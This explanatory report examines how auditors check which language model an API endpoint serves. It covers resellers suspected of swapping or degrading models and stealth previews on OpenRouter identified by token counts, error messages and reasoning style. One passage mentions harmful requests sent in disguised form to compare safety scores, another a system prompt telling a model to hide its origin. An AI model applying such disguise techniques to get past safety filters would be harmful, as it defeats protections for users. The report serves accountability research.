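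The auditor can also cause a difference by mistake. A chat template is the formatting that a host's software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. The standard template for Llama 3.1 adds the current date, but the token counts that providers reported for each prompt didn't match that template. They matched the Llama 3 template, so the researchers switched to it. Otherwise, they would have given the reference model different prompts from the ones the endpoints received.

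It is hard to tell why Perplexity's Llama 3 8B answered differently from the reference model. One prompt asked for the continuation of a passage listing a book of interviews about horror films. Perplexity's three sample answers all gave the same publisher and year, while the reference model's three disagreed about these details. A lower temperature would make answers less varied in this way, but so could other changes. The measured distance between Perplexity's outputs and the reference model's was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model swap could produce a difference that large, but the distance doesn't show that Perplexity made one.

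A different distribution of answers isn't necessarily worse. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the full-precision Llama 3.1 8B scored 67%, and Fireworks' endpoint for that model scored 68% despite failing the equality test. Amazon's scored 52%, between the full-precision score and the 39% that the researchers got at half precision, a version they accepted as genuine. Groq's 26% and Perplexity's 6% are harder to excuse, since a customer would get much less working code from either.

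### Finding the unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* deals with closed models such as GPT-5, whose weights an auditor can't run. The researchers started with papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had published their code. Of the 92 projects they found that used LLM APIs, 21 called at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, found more projects and resellers, and repeated the process until nothing new appeared.

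This search found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The researchers searched specifically for papers that used resellers, so the 21 of 92 is a better guide to how common the practice was. An address in a paper's code doesn't prove that the published results came through that reseller.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three of the 17 in depth, which they call A, E and H. They chose these three because they were popular and open to the public, and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Individuals ran A and E, and a registered company ran H. E openly listed some of its offers as distilled or degraded, so the researchers tested only offers labelled as coming from the official source.

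### The 24 fingerprint checks

Each reseller offered the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints to check. The researchers used LLMmap, the classifier that identifies a model from its answers to a few questions, and extended its list from 42 models to 60. It named the wrong model for 11 of the 24 endpoints, which is the 45.83% in the paper's abstract. The table shows the model it named in each case:

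| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5 7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | GLM-4 9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct | Gemma 2 9B |
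| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only four of the 11 failures point to another developer's model. The other seven are confusions between related models, and some would be odd substitutions for a dishonest host to make. In four cases LLMmap named a larger or newer model than the advertised one. The paper describes A's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a swap to a cheaper model, but according to the paper's own price list, Google charged three times as much for input to Gemini 2.5 Flash as to 2.0 Flash, and six times as much for output. A itself sold 2.5 Flash for less than 2.0 Flash, so it may have had a cheap source of 2.5 Flash.

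DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat appear to be the same model with reasoning switched on and off, since sellers A and E offered them as two modes of DeepSeek V3.2. A customer who paid for reasoning and didn't get it has grounds to complain, but the host could still have been running the right weights.

LLMmap's match of two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4 9B, a small open model, is also doubtful. The endpoints scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the researchers acknowledge that a 9-billion-parameter model should have done much worse. LLMmap had to choose from its list of 60 models, so GLM-4 may have been the nearest match for a model that wasn't on the list. The resellers could also have sent different requests to different models.

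### How well the fingerprint was validated

The researchers ran the same check on the eight official endpoints, and LLMmap identified all eight correctly. This is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but with only eight trials the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. LLMmap had also learned to recognise these models from the official services' own answers. The check therefore shows that LLMmap works on the services it learned from, but not whether it would recognise a genuine model that another company provides with its own settings.

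The audit also included a testbed of endpoints known to be honest or deceptive. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the deceptive ones. The equality test, used as a second check, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. These are the best available error rates for this audit, but they apply to the resellers only if the resellers' systems resemble the testbed.

### Correcting the failure rate for test errors

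An imperfect test fails some genuine endpoints and passes some false ones, so the failure rate differs from the share of false endpoints. Let π be the share of endpoints that are false, meaning that they don't serve the advertised model. If f is the share of genuine endpoints that fail and s is the share of false endpoints that fail, then the observed failure rate is

r = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

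π = (r − f) / (s − f)

If 10% of genuine endpoints and 90% of false ones fail, an observed failure rate of r = 45.83% puts the share of false endpoints at (0.4583 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 45%. This is close to r because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If 30% of genuine endpoints fail instead, the estimate drops to about 26%. These error rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on real resellers.

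Small numbers add more uncertainty. If the 24 checks were independent, 11 failures would give a 95% interval of about 28% to 65% for the failure rate. Putting the ends of that interval through the same formula gives the last column:

| Genuine endpoints that fail | False endpoints that fail | Estimated share that are false | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (testbed) | 95% (testbed) | 47% | 27% to 67% |
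| 10% (illustrative) | 90% (illustrative) | 45% | 22% to 69% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 90% (illustrative) | 26% | 0% to 58% |

In the last row, the 11 failures would be compatible with no false endpoints. The eight correct results on official endpoints don't quite rule out a false alarm rate of 30%.

The true ranges are probably wider, because the checks weren't independent. They covered three companies and eight models, and LLMmap gave GPT-5 the same wrong name at resellers A and E, and did the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two resellers may have bought access from the same supplier, or LLMmap may have made the same mistake twice. The researchers also chose popular resellers, so the estimate can't be extended to the other 14.

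### Evidence from accuracy

The largest performance gap in the study is on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged 36.95%. The worst was 47.21 percentage points below the official score. On questions about American law, all three resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

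Yet LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three, so the most striking evidence of poor service comes from endpoints that passed the identity check. The researchers conjecture that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Running the official model with reasoning off would test directly whether that alone could lower the score so far. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro at A scored 40 points below the official service on AIME 2025, although it passed both the fingerprint check and the equality test.

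Across all 24 endpoints, accuracy was almost unrelated to whether an endpoint was correctly named. In a regression that controlled for price and other factors, wrongly named endpoints lost 0.22 points more accuracy than the others, with a standard error of 7.25. When the researchers excluded the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, the extra loss rose to 7.72 points, which was borderline statistically significant. But they excluded those endpoints after seeing that their results didn't fit the pattern, and for that reason, so the second result is weak support for the fingerprint.

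Accuracy is more useful in individual cases. The most convincing example of a swap is H's GPT-4o-mini. LLMmap identified it as Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another developer. Its answers also differed from the official ones in the equality test, and its score on AIME 2025 fell sharply. H charged 9% more than OpenAI's price for GPT-4o-mini.

### Evidence from the equality test, safety and response times

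According to the paper's summary of all the evidence, the equality test flagged 10 of the 11 endpoints that LLMmap had named wrongly and 5 of the 13 it had named correctly. The close agreement on the 11 makes it unlikely that those failures were random noise. It is much weaker evidence that the resellers were running other models, because a hidden system prompt or a changed reasoning setting could make an endpoint fail both tests.

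The safety results have the same weakness. The researchers sent harmful requests in disguised form and had another model score how harmful the replies were, from 0 to 1. For one kind of disguise, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A reseller's content filter or weaker reasoning could cause this difference, since the model has to decode the request before it can comply. For GPT-5-mini, the paper reports that one score at A was double the official one, but the scores were only 0.04 and 0.02.

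Response times could in principle provide independent evidence of which model is answering, since they don't depend on the wording of answers, but irregular times are little help in practice. The researchers compared how much response times varied at the resellers and at the official services, using two sets of questions for each endpoint. In 35% of these comparisons, the variation at the reseller was more than twice as large. This happened at all three resellers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which always passed the identity checks, and at none of them for GPT-5, which failed at two. Irregular response times show that the service is unstable, as expected when requests pass through an extra company that retries failed calls or switches suppliers.

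The number of tokens in each answer also varied more at some resellers. That number depends partly on how long the model reasoned, so a changed reasoning setting would affect it too.

The study gives good evidence that many of these endpoints were poor substitutes for the official services, which is enough to support its advice that scientists shouldn't rely on them. The evidence that the resellers were deliberately running other models is strong for only a few of the 11 endpoints.

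### Replies from providers and a later audit

The host's records or an admission would be the best way to resolve such a case. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and received what they call "partial acknowledgment", but they give no details. They didn't contact the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change their service during the study, so the paper contains no explanation from the accused companies. By the paper's latest version, four of the 17 resellers had closed, and some other sellers of model access had begun to display "model verification passed" badges. The researchers don't claim that their work caused either change.

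*One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner's July 2026 study of one-word answers, covered 165 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The tests cost $34.44 in total, so a customer could afford to repeat an audit often, which matters because hosts can change their systems at any time. Bruckner had to exclude some endpoints because their hosts ignored his instruction to switch off reasoning. An auditor who missed this could have attributed the changed answers to a different model.

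Bruckner couldn't distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model from those of an open Qwen model. The company may have built its product on Qwen, and if it had always sold that model under its own name, there was no swap. The fingerprint is also only a rough guide to ancestry. Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. He presents the match as an anomaly that others can check, not as proof of the model's origin.

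## Case reports of models identified by their behaviour

An auditor of a live service rarely finds out which model was answering. Stealth models are an exception. A company offers these under a code name, without saying who made them, usually to collect feedback before a launch. Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha appeared this way on OpenRouter in 2026. Outsiders published guesses about each one, and each developer later came forward, so the guesses can be checked.

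### Pony Alpha and token counts

A model called Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February 2026. Posts online had predicted that Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, would release its GLM-5 model that month. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) tried to find out whether Pony Alpha was GLM-5 by working out which tokenizer it used.

Tokenizers from different developers often split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and an API usually reports how many tokens a request contained. The reported number includes the system prompt and other hidden text, so the tester has to compare two requests. In davedean's example, "Hello" gives a count of 2,014 and "Hello elephant" gives 2,018, so the extra word takes up four tokens. A tokenizer that stores "elephant" as a single token would have given 2,015.

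Hugging Face offers copies of many developers' tokenizers, so davedean could run four of them on 17 short strings and compare the counts with Pony Alpha's. The table shows five of the strings and the overall score:

| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The quick brown fox…" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| "Привет мир" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
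| Two control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches out of 17 | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The wrong tokenizers still matched on 10 or 11 of the 17 strings, largely because six strings gave the same count with all four tokenizers and so couldn't distinguish between them. On the remaining 11, GLM-4 matched ten times and the other tokenizers four or five times. The control markers were especially useful because a tokenizer stores its own markers as single tokens and usually splits another developer's markers into several.

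The emoji were the only mismatch with GLM-4. davedean suggested that Zhipu might have updated its tokenizer slightly, which would support the idea of a new GLM model. That is possible, but a matching count would also have favoured Zhipu, so on this reading the emoji could hardly have counted against the conclusion.

The test could identify only a family of tokenizers, as davedean acknowledged, and a GLM-4.8 would probably have given the same counts as a GLM-5. Narrowing the match to GLM-5 relied on the launch rumours and on reports that Pony Alpha's answers were good. Zhipu confirmed the match five days after the model appeared, saying it was part of its GLM-5 system, according to NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*.

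### Hunter Alpha and reasoning style

That article, a syndicated Reuters report, is mainly about Hunter Alpha, a model that appeared on 11 March 2026. Many developers suspected it was a test version of DeepSeek V4, which Chinese media expected in April. In its replies to Reuters, Hunter Alpha was described as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same date that appeared in replies from DeepSeek's chatbot. Its profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it can process at once) of a million tokens, both similar to the figures rumoured for V4.

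Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the strongest clue to Hunter Alpha's identity was how it reasoned before answering. He told Reuters that reasoning style "is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a model was trained". Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4 because he saw differences from DeepSeek's existing models in its token-related behaviour and architecture.

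On 18 March, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", its new model. The model's old OpenRouter listing, *Hunter Alpha*, now has a notice to the same effect.

DeepSeek released V4 five weeks later, so the clue about size can be checked. The V4 figures come from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Context window |
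|---|---|---|
| Hunter Alpha, as advertised | 1 trillion | 1 million tokens |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | Over 1 trillion | Up to 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1 million tokens |

Hunter Alpha's advertised size was accurate, but it matched a rumoured size for V4, not the actual size of either V4 version. Its context window was consistent with both companies' models, so it couldn't show which company had made Hunter Alpha.

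The training date was also poor evidence for the V4 theory. It matched that of DeepSeek's existing chatbot, but a next-generation model might well have had newer data.

The match could be false if another developer's model happens to reason in a similar way, even if Dewhurst is right that reasoning style is hard to disguise. A style that a host can't hide only makes a missed match less likely. The news report doesn't say how often other companies' models show the same pattern. If V4 had a 90% chance of showing it and a rival Chinese model had a 45% chance, the match would only double the odds in favour of V4.

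Any real resemblance may have come from shared training methods. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's MiMo team, used to work at DeepSeek and helped to build its R1 model. Researchers can take training methods with them when they change jobs, so two models could reason alike without sharing any weights. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and the resemblance may have been slight.

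Ozkul's conclusion was correct, but the news reports don't include his measurements or mention him naming Xiaomi. His evidence was also inconclusive, because DeepSeek could have given V4 a new tokenizer and a new design, which would have made it differ from the company's older models too.

### What Ox Alpha's token counts showed

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 and was soon used more than twice as much as DeepSeek on OpenRouter. Asking the model who made it was pointless because its system prompt told it not to reveal anything about its origin. The research firm CTGT found that instruction while testing the model, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

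Testers therefore counted tokens again. According to International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access*, the website Explainx.ai had reported by 22 August that 30 out of 30 strings matched the GLM tokenizer. Two days later, CTGT published a match on all 11 of its strings, which included Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji.

The largest published comparison used 50 strings. Jonathan Turner collected it from other people's work and didn't rerun it. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026), a summary on a browser company's website, warns that the figures are unverified:

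| Compared model | Strings with the same count as Ox Alpha |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 50 of 50 |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | 18 of 50 |
| Gemini (Google) | 11 of 50 |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 50 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 9 of 50 |

Some analysts had suggested Xiaomi because it had released Hunter Alpha in the same way. If the figures are right, they are strong evidence against this, unless Xiaomi had switched tokenizers.

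The 50 matches can't establish that Zhipu made the model, however. If each string independently had a 36% chance of matching, which is MiMo's rate, all 50 would match by accident about once in 10²² attempts. The main alternative is that another company fine-tuned one of the GLM models Zhipu had already published, or reused its tokenizer for a model of its own. All 50 strings could match in that case too. The likelihood ratio between "Zhipu made this" and "somebody else used Zhipu's tokenizer" would then be 1, and adding more strings wouldn't change it.

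A shared vocabulary doesn't mean shared weights either, even within one company. CTGT had matched Ox Alpha to the vocabulary of the GLM-5 series as a whole. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* compares the model Zhipu eventually released with the earlier GLM-5.2. The new model has 320 billion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, so they can't have the same weights. The designs also differ. In the new model, 34 layers use a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to the others) taken from another company's Kimi models, and another component is in the style of DeepSeek V4. Developers evidently borrow each other's designs, so architectural clues such as Ozkul's can be ambiguous too.

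Four video clips provided a second kind of token count. They used 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens with Ox Alpha, exactly as many as with GLM-5V-Turbo, Zhipu's model for images and video. This suggests that both models convert video into tokens the same way, although four clips are a small sample and two of them gave the same number. No released GLM model matched Ox Alpha completely. GLM-5.3 accepted only text, and GLM-5V-Turbo had a context window of 200,000 tokens compared with Ox Alpha's million. Turner therefore described Ox Alpha only as "a GLM-family model".

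### A tokenizer reading that pointed to Microsoft

Token counts also led people away from the right answer. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, an online news item, reported that the model used cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer. It took this as evidence against a Chinese developer and said that speculation had moved to MAI 2, an upcoming Microsoft model. It cited the technology site Wccftech. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao says in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍* that Wccftech had at first favoured GLM and then added Microsoft as a possibility.

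Neither account gives the counts behind the OpenAI reading, so it is hard to say what went wrong. Someone may have tested too few strings, or only strings that both tokenizers split the same way. In the Pony Alpha test, anyone who used only the six uninformative strings would have found a perfect match with Llama 3. Publishing the scores of rival tokenizers on the same strings, as Turner and davedean did, lets readers spot that mistake.

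The same news item also listed DeepSeek as a candidate because V4 had supposedly debuted in a similar way, under the name Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha as its own model five months earlier, so the item was using a misidentification that had already been corrected as evidence in a new case.

### Error messages and other signs of the server

A server's software can reject a badly formed request before the model runs. Programmers write the error message, so it can be the same whichever model the server uses. According to The Next Web, Ox Alpha's endpoint returned the same "incorrect role information" error as GLM models on Zhipu's own service. According to Turner's article, error codes 1210 and 1214 and messages from the server's Java software were also byte-for-byte identical to those for GLM-5.3.

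This is good evidence that Ox Alpha ran on Zhipu's systems. By itself it doesn't show who made the model, since Zhipu could have been hosting it for another company. Anyone can also download an open GLM model and run it on a server with different error messages. When requests pass through a reseller, an error may come from the reseller's software and reveal nothing about the final host.

Server clues were more useful here because of what the platform had disclosed. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the listing from before the reveal, states that one outside provider had developed the model and was operating it, and that OpenRouter forwarded every request to that provider. If the listing was accurate, the error messages that identified the server's operator also identified the model's developer.

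Two other clues came from the interface. The highest temperature it accepted was 1.0, the top of Zhipu's documented range, and users couldn't switch reasoning off. The temperature limit fits Zhipu better than Google, OpenAI or xAI. The Next Web writes that it rules those three out, but a host can choose a different limit for a preview.

The number of separate clues is easy to overstate. TinyFish's *221000 developers sent their code to a model* counts "four independent evidence classes": a Java stack trace (a technical error report), error code 1214, 30 tokenizer matches and 95 matching vocabulary entries. But the first two are both signs of the server, and the last two are both signs of the vocabulary. All four could have been the same if Zhipu had been hosting another company's fine-tuned version of GLM.

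### What the model's answers revealed

Most of the evidence about Ox Alpha came from the systems around the model. CTGT also compared its replies to politically sensitive prompts with its replies to matched neutral ones. On Xinjiang and Taiwan, Ox Alpha answered much as an American model would. But on questions about Xi Jinping and the Chinese government's domestic legitimacy, CTGT couldn't statistically distinguish it from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

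A tester who asked Ox Alpha only about Taiwan could have guessed that its developer was American, and one who asked only about Xi could have guessed DeepSeek. The full set of prompts distinguished it better from DeepSeek V4 Flash, because almost all of Ox Alpha's measured censorship was on a few topics, whereas DeepSeek's model slanted its answers on nearly every topic. Ox Alpha's pattern could be evidence that Zhipu made it only if Zhipu's other models shared the pattern, and the published account compares Ox Alpha mainly with DeepSeek.

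Five of the 76 sensitive answers opened in the style of an official Chinese statement. CTGT treated this only as supporting evidence, because the same style is common in Chinese developers' training data. Single answers were also unreliable. The model refused a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full when CTGT asked again with identical settings.

### How the developers settled the question

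Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a new GLM model. Its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha". The company also published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

A developer's statement is much better evidence than a token count, but the developer has an interest in making it. Ox Alpha was the most popular model on OpenRouter, so any company would have liked the credit. A false claim would have been risky, though, since the real developer could have contradicted it at once. In Hunter Alpha's case, OpenRouter, which had dealt with the provider, gave some support to Xiaomi's statement by changing its listing to match.

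These statements are stronger evidence of who developed the models than of which exact weights were used. Xiaomi says it kept improving MiMo-V2-Pro during the week of the preview, so an equality test comparing saved Hunter Alpha answers with the finished product's might well have found a difference even though Xiaomi was telling the truth. The published GLM-5.3-Flash weights allow the same comparison for Ox Alpha, but that test could also find a difference if Zhipu changed the model before release.

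### Why these cases give no error rate

Token counts did well in these cases, apart from the reading that pointed to Microsoft, while reasoning style and advertised size failed in the one case where people relied on them. There are too few cases to give a reliable success rate. Ox Alpha was only the fifth stealth model on OpenRouter in about six months, according to a count by the website Coursiv cited in International Business Times. Nobody applied one fixed method to all five, and even if one method had correctly identified them all, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

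The public record also overrepresents successful guesses. Many people guessed who had developed each model, so someone was likely to be right, and correct guesses attract attention once the developer is revealed. Some guesses needed little evidence from the model. After Pony Alpha, Zhipu was an obvious suspect for any new stealth model, so anyone who guessed Zhipu for Ox Alpha would have been right without running a test.

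A case can be recorded as solved only if somebody claims the model. This selection effect may not have distorted the OpenRouter cases much, since TinyFish says that developers eventually claimed all four of the earlier stealth models. It matters more in disputes where the host has a reason to stay silent. If testers misidentify the model behind a dishonest reseller, there may never be an announcement to correct them.

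The companies behind stealth previews also have little reason to hide well, since they intend to reveal themselves within days or weeks. Zhipu told Ox Alpha to conceal its origin but left its usual error messages in place. A company running a stolen model would have more reason to change them, and it could also alter the token counts, since the host reports them.

To measure a method's error rate using stealth models, testers would have to apply it to every such model that appears and publish each verdict before the developer comes forward.
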